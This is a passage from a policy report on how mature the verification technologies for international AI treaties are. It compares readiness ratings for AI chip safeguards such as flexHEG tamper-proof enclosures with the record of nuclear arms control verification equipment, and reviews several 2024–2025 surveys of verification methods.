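| Illustrative level | TRL 9 | TRL 4 |

The first rating is based on commercial service, in which customers use the product for its intended purpose and under the conditions Nvidia designed it for. The 2025 attacks do not change how much operational experience the product has, although a cautious customer might now ask whether those conditions are still realistic.

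The second rating is debatable. Under NASA's rule for a proven system in a new environment, it would start at level 5, which is too high if the relevant environment includes a hostile owner with a good laboratory. Level 4 is easier to defend, because RAND found no protection against physical attack and later attacks on commercial TEEs succeeded. An assessor who also required complete workload certificates might choose level 3, because only a limited version of them exists. Ansari, too, rates commercial and governance-grade attestation separately.

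An optimist could argue that cameras and frequent inspections would make the prover's data centre resemble a well-guarded commercial one. Under NASA's rule, that could justify starting at level 6 or 7. The parties would then be rating the chip, cameras and inspectors together, and the weakest of these would set the level.

To raise the chip's own rating, the parties could give samples to a well-equipped laboratory for several months and ask it to forge the chips' reports. If the laboratory found a flaw in the firmware, Nvidia might be able to fix it with an update, but a flaw in the silicon would usually remain for the life of the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

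## How nuclear arms control judged its own verification equipment

Inspectors have to measure a nuclear warhead in its owner's building, with an instrument whose readings the owner may want to falsify. Arms control specialists have worked on this problem for decades. Two governments have to accept such an instrument before inspectors can use it, and they have different reasons for refusing.

### Two approvals for one instrument

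Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle some of its warheads, and an inspector wants to confirm that a closed container holds one. The state, called the host, cannot open the container without revealing the weapon's design. A radiation detector can help, because plutonium and highly enriched uranium give off gamma rays and neutrons that identify them from a few metres away. But the radiation can also reveal something of the warhead's structure, and a dishonest host could try to imitate it with other radioactive material.

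Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) describe in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* what each side needs before it accepts the detector. The inspector needs authentication, which establishes that the data come from the claimed measurement and that nobody has tampered with the data or the equipment. The host needs certification, which assures it that the device is safe to operate in its facility and collects no design secrets. In the terms used so far, the host is the prover and the inspector works for the verifier.

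The inspector's authentication of a device and the host's certification of it tend to undo each other. The inspector would like to bring the device, look at the raw data and take everything home for examination, while the host would rather supply the device, keep it afterwards and release nothing. If either side has the device to itself overnight, the other has to approve it again. After a measurement, the device's memory may hold secrets, so the host may never let it leave.

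*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the usual procedure for missile inspections under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The host country supplied some of the inspectors' equipment and checked the rest. The inspectors could then check their instruments for sabotage by testing them on calibration standards, which are objects with known properties. This works well for a scale but less well for a computer, because a hidden function can stay inactive during calibration and start later.

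One remedy is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose among them at random. Suppose, for example, that the host has held ten devices in its custody. The inspector picks one for the measurement and takes three others home to take apart. If the host has altered two of the ten, it will get a falsified reading and escape detection about 13 per cent of the time, and the inspector will find an altered device about 53 per cent of the time. Altering any other number would not improve the host's chances. The calculation assumes that the inspector's laboratory recognises every alteration. It also does not hold if the flaw is in the common design, because all ten devices would then have it and might look correct.

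### A device that shows only pass or fail

An information barrier is a combination of hardware and procedures that lets an inspector learn one agreed fact and nothing else. In an American design from about 2001, the radiation detectors and the computer that analysed their data sat inside a closed system. The display, controls and power supply were outside, and everything that passed in or out went through a filter.

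Mayhew and colleagues describe two ways of choosing the agreed fact. The device can check attributes, such as whether the gamma rays' energy falls within a certain range. A narrow range may reveal secrets, but a wide one is easier to satisfy with a fake. Or the device can compare the item with a template and report whether the two match. The template is a set of measurements from a warhead that inspectors have picked, perhaps at random from the declared stockpile.

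The British and Norwegian governments began building an attribute device together in 2007 and reported their progress in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). The device measures gamma rays to work out the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 and shows a pass if the ratio is above an agreed threshold. For example, plutonium that is 94 per cent plutonium-239 and 6 per cent plutonium-240 has a ratio of about 16 to 1. If the threshold were 9 to 1, the inspector would see a pass but not the actual ratio, which the host may regard as secret.

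The threshold has to stay fixed, because an inspector who could change it between readings would learn the ratio. Each pass or fail can halve the range in which the ratio might lie, so ten readings would narrow that range about a thousandfold.

The designers kept the instrument simple so that both sides could understand it. It runs on a battery, uses standard commercial components and has an 8-bit processor, much less powerful than the Intel 386 and 486 chips in the American system. They also wrote two versions of the software that perform the same analysis, to find out which would be easier to authenticate. One is in the high-level language Ada and the other is in assembly code, which is much closer to the instructions the processor carries out.

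In autumn 2012 the team tested the device at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on plutonium samples of several hundred grams with different isotopic ratios. The team then made the analysis more accurate and tested the new version in 2014 on internationally recognised plutonium standards. From these tests, the team could estimate how often the device would wrongly pass or fail a sample in a laboratory.

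It remains unclear what a pass means when nobody has told the inspector what is in the container. Norway and the United Kingdom's device establishes the grade of the plutonium, but a plain lump of the same material would also pass, so the inspector needs other evidence that the item is a warhead. The two countries call the device a research tool and warn that several factors would make it difficult to use in a real inspection. They also describe authenticating equipment, and then guarding it so that it stays authenticated, as elaborate and time-consuming.

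An exercise in 2010 had already shown how much verification equipment depends on the conditions in which it is used. Norwegian experts played inspectors at a British nuclear weapons establishment and had to plan how to use seals and a radiation detector. For security reasons, the hosts would not give them the building's plans or discuss how the containers were made. The inspectors therefore could not judge how vulnerable the seals or the detector would be, or rule out that the host would falsify the measurement. They left without a suitable inspection strategy. Better instruments would not have helped them much, and a readiness rating for the detector alone would not have revealed the problem.

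A later American and British system, based on a commercial neutron counter, estimates the mass of plutonium-240 behind an information barrier. According to Kerr, Decman and colleagues (2017), in *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System*, the developers built it for a joint exercise in 2011, and the two countries tested a modified version extensively in 2013 and 2014. Kerr and colleagues conclude that such a system can be deployed quickly, but describe it as a proof of principle.

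Mayhew and colleagues report that no treaty has yet used a system of this kind to identify warheads. The nearest attempt was the Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, in which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on placing surplus weapons material under IAEA monitoring. They developed an attribute system with an information barrier for plutonium. The project ended mainly because political support faded, but the three parties had also not settled how to authenticate the equipment.

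### Routine approval and the seal tests

The IAEA deals with less secretive hosts. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons, and the secrets in those plants are mostly commercial. The agency can therefore approve an instrument once and use it in many countries. Its technical staff test new equipment in the laboratory and in working facilities before authorising it for routine inspections. For seals, cameras and other equipment that stays in a plant between visits, outside specialists normally carry out a separate vulnerability assessment before authorisation, looking for ways to defeat the device.

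Inspectors also keep checking equipment after it has been approved and is in use. According to Baker, they typically put tamper-indicating devices on items such as cameras, authenticate the data and test the instruments with calibration materials.

Research on seals shows why someone has to try to defeat a device before inspectors rely on it. Seals, like some proposed safeguards for AI chips, are tamper-evident, meaning they are designed to reveal entry rather than prevent it. An attacker defeats a seal by getting in without leaving signs that the inspector will notice.

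A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, first tested 79 seals with no electrical parts, some of which were in use or under consideration for nuclear security and weapons control. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* reports that the team learned to defeat all 79 quickly and with simple means. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, added 198 seals, including electronic ones. By then the team had demonstrated 289 successful attacks, at least one for each seal. Expensive seals were not reliably better than cheap ones, and high-tech seals were no harder to defeat than many simple ones.

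By 2006 the researchers had published figures for 244 designs. More than half were in use for critical applications, and about 19 per cent had some role in nuclear safeguards.

| Result for 244 seal designs | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of repeating the attack on another seal | 62 cents | 9 cents |

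On average, a seal took only about a quarter of a second longer to defeat for each extra dollar it cost. The last row of the table matters most for a treaty, because an attacker who has worked out how to defeat one seal can defeat the next for a few cents.

Many of these products had been in use for years, and their makers could have claimed level 9 on the TRL scale. But most users never face a skilled attacker and might not notice one if they did.

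Seals may still be useful despite these results. The times in the table exclude the work of devising an attack, which takes longer than carrying it out. An attacker in a monitored plant might also have to work in front of a camera and could not know when inspectors would arrive. Johnston and colleagues found that simple changes to a seal, or to the way people use it, often improve it dramatically, but that users almost never make them. They also found that users need better training in detecting tampering, so an assessor should test the seal together with the inspector who will examine it.

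### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union tried out their verification equipment on each other's nuclear explosions. They had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because of doubts about how accurately it could measure Soviet tests from a distance. The American side wanted to use a method that required access to the test site. Engineers bury a cable close to the explosive, and the spreading shock wave crushes the cable from one end. The engineers send electrical pulses along the cable to measure how fast it is getting shorter, and use that rate to calculate the energy of the explosion. The Soviet side preferred seismic measurements.

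In August, Soviet scientists brought instruments to the Nevada test site and measured an American explosion. In September, American scientists brought theirs to Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, and measured a Soviet explosion. Each host also measured its own explosion so the governments could compare results. They then negotiated new verification rules for the treaty, which entered into force in 1990.

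The experiment was a demonstration in an operational environment. Foreign specialists used real instruments on a real explosion at a rival's most sensitive sites, under the rival's security rules. Each government also learned what the other's equipment did and what hosting foreign teams would be like.

However, neither host was trying to falsify the result, since both had agreed to the experiment and had reason to want it to succeed. The experiment therefore provided good evidence about the method's accuracy and whether a host could tolerate it, but little about its resistance to cheating. To test that, the two governments would have had to add a second stage in which the host tried to deceive the visitors' instruments and afterwards told them how, which a host might be reluctant to do.

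### Readiness levels in nuclear verification

In nuclear arms control, TRLs have mostly been a tool for funding and managing research. The decision to accept an instrument under a treaty depends on authentication and certification.

The publications on warhead measurement discussed here describe maturity in words that are hard to convert into readiness levels. Norway and the United Kingdom report a system that works "in a laboratory environment", Kerr and colleagues report a proof of principle, and Mayhew and colleagues describe systems that are "somewhat mature". The British and Norwegian device measured real plutonium at a licensed nuclear site, which could justify level 5 or even 6. But the published tests measured accuracy, not resistance to deception by the host, so an assessor who required both would have to assign level 4.

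American specialists developed a separate grade for the inspector's side of the question, the authentication assurance level. As its name suggests, it concerns how far one can trust that a system is authentic. An instrument could be highly mature and still score badly on it. DeVaney, Kouzes and colleagues (2001) applied the grade to a measurement system in a report for the US Department of Energy, *Authentication Assurance Level Application to the Inventory Sampling Measurement System*. Early American information barriers show why a separate grade was useful. Their designers concentrated mostly on protecting the host's secrets and treated authentication as an afterthought, which later caused serious practical problems.

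### How far the comparison with AI holds

In 2023, Baker, who also led the 2025 study of AI verification discussed above, examined whether the nuclear record gives grounds for optimism about AI treaties. Baker concluded, with qualifications, that it does. For treaties on large-scale AI training, most of the foreseeable difficulties could become ones that nuclear negotiators have already overcome. For example, states have accepted foreign inspectors close to their missiles and have told each other where their nuclear weapon bases are.

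The record is good, with one important exception. Baker divides nuclear agreements into those that stop more states from getting nuclear weapons, those that limit American and Russian arsenals, and those that ban tests. In each group, the strongest monitoring system in wide use has had no known major failure. The exception is the IAEA's earlier, weaker system, which repeatedly missed secret facilities. Iraq came close to building a bomb while inspectors were visiting. It worked where the IAEA had no instruments to defeat, including in buildings next to the ones they inspected.

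This record is weaker evidence about the equipment than it may appear, because few states determined to cheat have tested the instruments in service. Baker found no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards. It is also widely believed that neither the United States nor Russia tried to keep far more long-range weapons than their treaties allowed. The monitoring may have deterred such attempts, and Baker counts their absence as some evidence that it did.

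Baker's optimism depends on preparations that governments have yet to complete, the first of which is to develop secure and affordable ways of checking AI hardware without exposing its owner's secrets. The comparison therefore supports the view that states might accept such equipment if it existed, but it cannot show that engineers will be able to build it. Baker finds no nuclear precedent for building it, because inspectors have never had to examine software or computer hardware to establish what a machine was being used for.

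The difference is partly physical. Plutonium gives off radiation that its owner cannot switch off, and uranium enrichment releases particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. AI training leaves no trace as specific as these, and a power meter shows only that a chip is busy.

The two kinds of treaty also differ in scale. A warhead treaty would probably need a modest stock of instruments, and both sides could examine some of them in great detail. An AI treaty would cover millions of chips, and each could be both an item under inspection and part of the measuring equipment. Baker leaves open whether inspection on the necessary scale would be affordable, although a rough estimate in the same report puts the direct cost of inspecting data centres at no more than states already accept for nuclear safeguards. That estimate excludes the cost of developing secure chips.

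AI chips also change faster than the nuclear field has approved equipment. Britain and Norway started work on their information barrier in 2007 and still called it a research tool eight years later, although its processor was far simpler than any AI chip. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year or two. If authenticating a chip took eight years, the approved model would be several generations old before a treaty could rely on it. A separate monitoring device that stays the same while the chips change would ease this problem, provided it could still read what the new chips do.

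Commercial secrecy is more familiar, since the IAEA has long protected the process designs of civilian plants. But in a plutonium measurement, inspectors can check the agreed fact, whether a ratio is above a threshold, without learning the warhead's design. In AI, a verifier would have to check what the chips computed, and that computation contains a developer's most valuable secrets. Baker does not claim to know whether a verifier could confirm compliance while learning as little as nuclear inspectors do.

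The nuclear methods that transfer most easily may therefore be the ones that need no new instrument. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses. It rates a shared database of public information on AI development as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. It gives a low rating to a compulsory inventory of the hardware in each data centre, because no international body has the power to demand one. The ratings take account of technical difficulty, institutions, politics and time, but not of how well a tool would work against a state that supplied false information. Inspectors could rely on a hardware inventory, in particular, only as far as they could check it.

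## The 2024 flexHEG memo: standard readiness levels applied to tamper-proof AI chips

Designers of AI verification equipment have used the standard scale more directly than nuclear specialists did. In August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* assigned readiness levels to the mechanisms of a proposed tamper-proof AI chip and set a target level for all of them. A flexHEG is a second processor that sits beside an AI chip in a sealed enclosure and checks whether the chip's work complies with agreed rules. If anyone opens the enclosure, the device disables itself. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency developed the original concept.

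### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

Cryptographic proofs can in theory verify some claims about computing without new hardware. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls such proofs "egregiously expensive" for AI. Confidential computing adds less overhead, but it relies on security features that the chip's manufacturer designed and keeps partly secret. A flexHEG would have a separate, open-source processor that every government could examine.

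Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe the design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report posted in September 2024. All data and instructions for the AI chip pass through the second processor, which can read, block, encrypt or sign them. The governments in charge can change the rules through a firmware update, which the processor accepts only if enough of them have signed it. The processor can also stop the AI chip if the owner has not installed an update for, say, three months.

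One possible rule is a limit on the computing that goes into a single AI model. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* how the processors could enforce this limit across many chips. Each processor counts its own chip's operations. When the chip sends data to another, the processor attaches a list of every chip whose work could have influenced that data, with a count for each. The receiving processor merges this list with its own and keeps the higher count for each chip. For a million chips, the list would be only about 30 megabytes.

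A single running total would be simpler but would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. Chip A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000 operations, although the two chips performed only 3,000.

A developer could also try to bring in the results of an earlier run disguised as training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could vouch for large inputs, or that the system could delay them for months. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need more than two years to build up a run ten times as large.

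These checks are useless if the prover can alter the processor or connect the AI chip to something else, so the design also needs the enclosure. Sensors inside it, with a battery in case the power fails, would detect an intrusion and trigger the disabling mechanism. That mechanism could be a large number of antifuses, tiny switches in the chip that a high voltage closes permanently. It could also be nanothermite, which burns hot enough to destroy the chip.

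### The memo's levels and its security requirement

The memo divides the system into four layers: the secure processor, the inputs it needs to judge compliance, tamper detection and response, and a power source that works offline. It colour-codes the mechanisms in these layers by readiness, from TRL 2 to TRL 6, and sets a goal of TRL 7 or above for all of them by the end of the project. It is also confident that a consolidated research effort could demonstrate "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. If both goals had the same deadline, any mechanism at TRL 2 would have had to rise five levels in 16 months.

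The memo separately requires that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the device. This is much more demanding than TRL 7, which calls for a prototype that works in an operational environment. The memo proposes no test for this requirement and does not state who should attack the prototypes, with what equipment or for how long. It also excludes the security of the assembly chain from its scope, although a state that assembled the devices could weaken them before they reached a data centre.

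Readiness levels suited the memo because it was partly an appeal to funders. The levels showed them which parts still needed basic research and which needed mainly engineering. The memo linked its levels to a British research council's funding guidance and invited teams to propose anything from a design on paper to a demonstration of the full system. A single rating for the whole system would have been less useful, since NASA's rule gives a system the level of its least mature element.

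The memo also stated the security requirement in words, so a careful funder would not have taken TRL 7 as a promise that the device could resist attack by a state. But a component's level did not show whether the remaining work was to make it cheaper, fit it into a server or stop a foreign laboratory from defeating it. Ansari's 2026 taxonomy, which includes flexHEG, lists classes of attacker beside its readiness ratings.

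### A tamper-detecting mesh at TRL 7

One of the memo's tamper detectors is an active mesh, a fine conductor that winds back and forth around the enclosure. A sensor measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance. Drilling through the enclosure would normally break or disturb the conductor, and the changed reading would trigger the disabling mechanism.

Manufacturers have protected cryptographic processors with secure enclosures for more than 20 years, but AI chips produce far more heat. Petrie and colleagues calculate that a copper wall two centimetres thick would make a 700-watt chip about 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. Some newer chips produce up to 1,200 watts. High temperatures may also change the calibration of the tamper sensors.

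To reach TRL 7, engineers would have to run a working AI chip inside a prototype enclosure in a data centre. The test would show whether the chip stays cool enough, whether the enclosure fits into a standard rack, and whether the sensors still work after months of heat and vibration.

A large enough trial would also measure false alarms. Suppose an operator has 100,000 enclosures, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year. If every alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the operator would lose about 100 chips a year, worth $3 million. To be 95 per cent confident that the annual false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.1 per cent, the engineers would need to run about 3,000 units for a year without a false alarm.

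The demonstration could include a simple attack, in which a technician drills into ten enclosures and all ten chips shut down. But a state laboratory could take a year and use a hundred spare enclosures to look for a better method. It might find the conductor with X-rays and bridge a section before cutting it, so that the reading hardly changes. Or it might let the mechanism disable the chip and then repair the damage. Petrie and colleagues ask whether an automated focused ion beam, which can alter microscopic circuits, could quickly repair antifuses.

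The memo's other intrusion detector measures how radio waves behave inside the enclosure. A prototype already existed, but according to Petrie and colleagues, its developers had tested it only against metallic probes, so the results did not show whether it would detect non-metallic ones.

A TRL 7 demonstration also would not show how much effort it takes to defeat each additional enclosure. Petrie and Aarne point out that a thief might need to break into only one device to get sensitive data, whereas a state trying to escape restrictions on its chips might have to break into thousands or millions. An enclosure could have the same readiness level whether an attack took a specialist a week per chip or a machine an hour. For 5,000 chips, the specialist would need about 100 years of work and the machine about seven months.

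### What the designers conceded

In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues still wanted the device to withstand attacks by states. They found from the public literature that the best enclosures were very difficult to defeat, but they were unsure whether a state could do it, and at what cost per device. They also proposed an easier goal, making each attack too expensive to be worthwhile. Their eleven open research questions include how secure the best current enclosures are and how to assess a finished flexHEG.

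By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne had become more pessimistic. They wrote that states "can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures", and still found the cost per device hard to estimate. At the time, IBM and a company called Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. Nobody had publicly broken these devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. The two companies published little about their physical defences, probably because hardware security often relies on secrecy. A flexHEG could hardly do the same, because every government would need to inspect its design.

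Petrie and Aarne also described the attacker in more detail than the memo had. They expect a state to cheat in secret, possibly with hundreds of specialists, when a treaty uses flexHEGs only for verification. The state might also help design the device and plant a weakness in it, such as an enclosure that is vulnerable to a particular laser attack. If a treaty instead relies on the chips to enforce its limits, a state could openly abandon the treaty and assign thousands of experts to removing the restrictions.

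A tamper-evident enclosure is enough against a state that has to avoid being caught, as long as inspectors can examine a sample of the chips. If the state no longer cares about being caught, the enclosure has to disable the chip before the state gains control of it.

The companion overview from the same month, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), also dropped the memo's promise to remove the need for chip registries and human inspections. Petrie and colleagues, who included Dalrymple, considered occasional inspections a practical necessity for early versions. They argued that complete trust in the software and the enclosure could not be justified until the technology had been widely used. Inspectors would also have to know where the chips were, which requires a registry.

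Petrie and Aarne expected that the first systems might rely heavily on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras. They acknowledge that Johnston and colleagues had defeated many seals, but argue that an attacker would struggle to tamper with a large share of the chips in a data centre without anyone noticing. This is plausible where cameras and inspectors are present, but it makes the chip's security depend on access to the building, which Petrie and Aarne had hoped to avoid.

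The standard of success had also changed. The memo called for a check with no viable workaround, whereas Petrie and Aarne wanted circumvention not to be worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. The second standard is more realistic, and a red team could provide evidence for it by recording the resources each successful attack required. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among its open challenges.

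### Four development projects

Petrie and Aarne set out a programme that they thought would cost $10 million to $100 million. They estimated the work in person-years instead of assigning readiness levels.

| Project | Intended result | Estimated work |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | A design that operators could add to existing data centres within one to three years | 2–10 person-years |
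| Trustworthy processor | A study of existing network controllers, and an open-source processor design | 12–44 person-years |
| Accurate record of computations | A way to describe work spread over many chips, with checks that the description is true | About 24 person-years |
| Automated rule checking | Algorithms that determine from the record whether the work complied | 4 person-years for basic rules, 10 or more for complex ones |

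These estimates total between 42 and just over 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining the results into one system. The processor would take the most work on the higher estimates. Petrie and Aarne preferred to put it in the network interface controller, which connects an AI chip to the rest of the data centre, because a third party could replace the controller without redesigning the chip.

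The enclosure has one of the smallest estimates because the project would adapt existing seals, locks and cameras and aim only for tamper evidence. The memo's hardest requirement, an enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state, falls outside the core programme and might become a separate project. Petrie and Aarne suggest that governments with classified knowledge may be better able to judge whether it is feasible. For the tamper-evident version, they call testing by an outside red team ideal but do not require it, even though the processor depends on the enclosure for physical security.

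Repairs are another difficulty. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected ones. Technicians need to reach faulty parts, but every authorised opening of an enclosure gives the prover a chance to tamper with it. One solution is to install spare chips inside each enclosure and leave the broken ones in place, but a larger enclosure would give an attacker more chips for each successful break-in.

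Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. They estimated that it could happen within two to four years if the parts were easy to add to existing equipment. If manufacturers had to build the parts into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in leading AI development.

### The prototype and the 2025 deadline

A team was already building a proof of concept when the interim report appeared. The device used off-the-shelf components and cost less than $5,000 per unit, mostly for the AI processor. Petrie and colleagues explained that it was intended to give other researchers a starting point, not to meet all of their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of power use.

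*Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, a forecasting article from about early 2026, reports that the team demonstrated an early prototype in November 2024. That month, flexHEG projects received about $4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. But the article also reports that flexHEGs were not ready for deployment and that there were "currently no active flexHEG projects".

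The evidence therefore suggests that the project missed its 2025 target. It produced a prototype, but the published accounts do not describe one that combined the processor with a self-disabling enclosure and worked in a data centre. An assessor would probably give the low-cost proof of concept level 4. The claim that work had stopped comes from a single article, though its author had consulted Evan Miyazono, who is also thanked in the flexHEG reports for discussions. Work may have resumed later in 2026.

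The article attributes the lack of progress to weak incentives to adopt the technology and to the high cost of something that may earn little revenue. The $4 million was less than half the lowest budget Petrie and Aarne later proposed. The missed target is therefore weak evidence that the design cannot work.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a related design that spreads thousands of small security circuits throughout a chip. Each circuit keeps essential functions running only if it has recently received authorisation. An attacker could not bypass them all by opening one enclosure, but manufacturers would have to build the circuits into new chips.

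Two start-ups were working on physical protection when the forecasting article appeared. Tamper Sec was developing components that operators could add to existing servers, and Earendil was developing hardware that destroys itself when someone tampers with it. According to the article, there was little public information about how secure either company's equipment was.

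## Surveys of 2024 and 2025: readiness in words, and security judged for the whole system

The flexHEG memo graded the parts of a single device. Researchers who compare all the ways of checking an AI treaty must assess methods ranging from satellite photographs to new chips, and the nine technology readiness levels fit many of these badly. A whistleblower programme, for instance, has no breadboard or prototype, although governments have run such programmes for years. Five surveys from 2024 and 2025 therefore describe readiness in words or judge the verification system as a whole. Aaron Scher worked on three of them, and Peter Barnett and Miles Brundage on two each, so agreement among the surveys is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate teams.

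### Access, research and ways to cheat

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose cooperation they require. A government can use five of them without asking the suspected state: satellite and infrared imagery, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers require the state to let inspectors in. Chip location tracking and automatic reporting by the chips require an agreement that covers the main hardware manufacturers.

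Wasil and colleagues assume that one party is hiding a violation, and they give a way to evade each verification method. A state could build a data centre underground and pump its heat into a large body of water, or put it inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use. It could falsify the logs before inspectors read them, or alter the firmware that is supposed to report forbidden work.

They also estimate whether each method needs little, some or significant further research. They note that whistleblowing has worked in other fields, that the expertise to inspect data centres exists but nobody has decided what standards inspectors should apply, and that location tracking still needs hardware development. None of these reasons concerns the evasion techniques, so a method can need little research and still be easy to evade. For example, banks have reported suspicious transactions for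 years, but a state could evade this reporting by buying its chips through shell companies.

Scher and Thiergart describe the attacker in more detail, as a state of the most capable class with physical access to the chips and possibly billions of dollars to spend on evasion. A good mechanism should make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. They conclude that the vast majority of the approaches they cover need years of research before anyone could use them.

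In an appendix, Scher and Thiergart grade the feasibility of each mechanism and estimate how many years it would take to design and implement. "High" means they know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means the mechanism needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. "Low" means the mechanism is a very difficult technological project or particularly hard to achieve politically. The estimates assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

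A mechanism can score well in this appendix despite doubts about its security. The appendix gives GPS tracking of chips a medium grade and an estimate of two to four years, but notes that GPS is easy to spoof. Location checks based on signal delays get a high grade, although it is unclear whether current chips can protect the secret key the checks rely on. Trusted execution environments get a medium grade and an estimate of one to four years, with a warning that existing versions may not withstand an adversary. The time estimates may reflect some of these doubts, since new chips would take longer, but readers cannot tell to what extent.

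MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 account of the report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more direct about location checks. It says current chip security was not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key.

### High, medium and low readiness

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) comes closest to a conventional readiness assessment. It grades 35 measures that governments could use to stop or restrict AI development. The table gives its definitions and some of its ratings, which it calls preliminary.

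| Readiness | Definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High | No technological hurdles | Periodic data centre inspections, tracking of chip shipments, whistleblowers |
| Medium | Real-world use needs significant effort | Moving AI chips into a few registered data centres, protecting model weights from theft |
| Low | No functional prototype, and important aspects still undefined | Hardware-enabled location tracking, monitoring through mechanisms in or beside the chip, automated auditors |

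The definitions do not mention an attacker. This omission matters most for data-centre-level monitoring, which gets a high rating. Barnett and colleagues include in this category methods that infer what chips are doing from outside measurements such as power use. Scher and Thiergart had warned that a state might defeat many such methods by running its training about 20 per cent slower to make it look like ordinary use of a finished model. A state could easily accept that delay.

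The one possible exception is monitoring through software, which gets a low rating. Barnett and colleagues write that it may be easier to subvert than other methods, but they do not say whether this affected the rating.

Location tracking received different readiness grades in two surveys because their definitions of readiness differed. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart gave the version based on signal delays a high grade. In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues, who include Scher, gave hardware-enabled location tracking a low one. The earlier grade depends on whether engineers know how to build the mechanism, and the later one on whether a working prototype exists. A list of required evidence, like the one GAO attaches to each TRL, would have made this difference clear.

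Such a list would also have clarified the low rating for monitoring through chip hardware. The flexHEG team had already demonstrated an early prototype, so the rating makes sense only if "functional" means a device that does the whole job, or if the undefined parts of the design outweighed the prototype. This matters because Ansari's 2026 taxonomy drew on these ratings.

Barnett and colleagues say more about what the ratings mean for policy. For each of five plans to halt or restrict AI, they mark each measure as required, possibly required or merely helpful. Most of the plans rely on measures with low readiness. One plan is a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. They think rival states could easily verify it without each other's help, because chip factories are few, large and fragile. Negotiators could therefore also make verification easier by choosing a different rule.

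### Four claims and six layers

Baker and colleagues do not grade individual mechanisms. They start with what would have to be true for the prover to have complied, and break this down into four claims:

- The declared work took place as described.
- The declared work followed the rules.
- The declared chips did no large amount of undeclared work.
- The prover has no large collection of undeclared chips.

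If all four are true, the prover cannot have committed a large violation, which Baker and colleagues define as one that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. But the prover needs to deceive the verifier about only one of them, and will choose the one where it is least likely to be caught. If the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of detecting deception about any of the first three claims but only a 40 per cent chance of finding hidden chips, the whole system has a detection rate of about 40 per cent, and improving the other checks would not raise it.

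Baker and colleagues mention two complications. The prover may choose a violation that is more likely to be detected if a safer one would cost too much. It may also spread a violation across several claims, so that each part is too small to notice.

The six layers described earlier follow from this scheme. A layer is a set of similar mechanisms, with at least one for each claim. Network taps, for example, can check declared work and reveal undeclared work on known chips, but they cannot find a secret data centre. A complete layer must also include a mechanism that can, such as tracing chips from the factory until they are destroyed.

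Baker and colleagues assessed mechanisms for effectiveness, false alarms, confidentiality, security, cost and setup time, and interviewed 18 experts. For the layers that depend on new technology, they list the problems researchers still have to solve. Network taps need a suitable design, a small computing cluster that both sides can secure, and a way to establish from the traffic that the chips ran only the declared work. Such a list is more useful to a funder than a readiness grade because it shows what work remains, although it does not show how close anyone is to finishing it.

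The list also covers more of the system than a rating of a finished device would. For example, to use disclosed chip designs, a verifier would have to scan finished chips and establish that they match the designs. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an unsolved problem.

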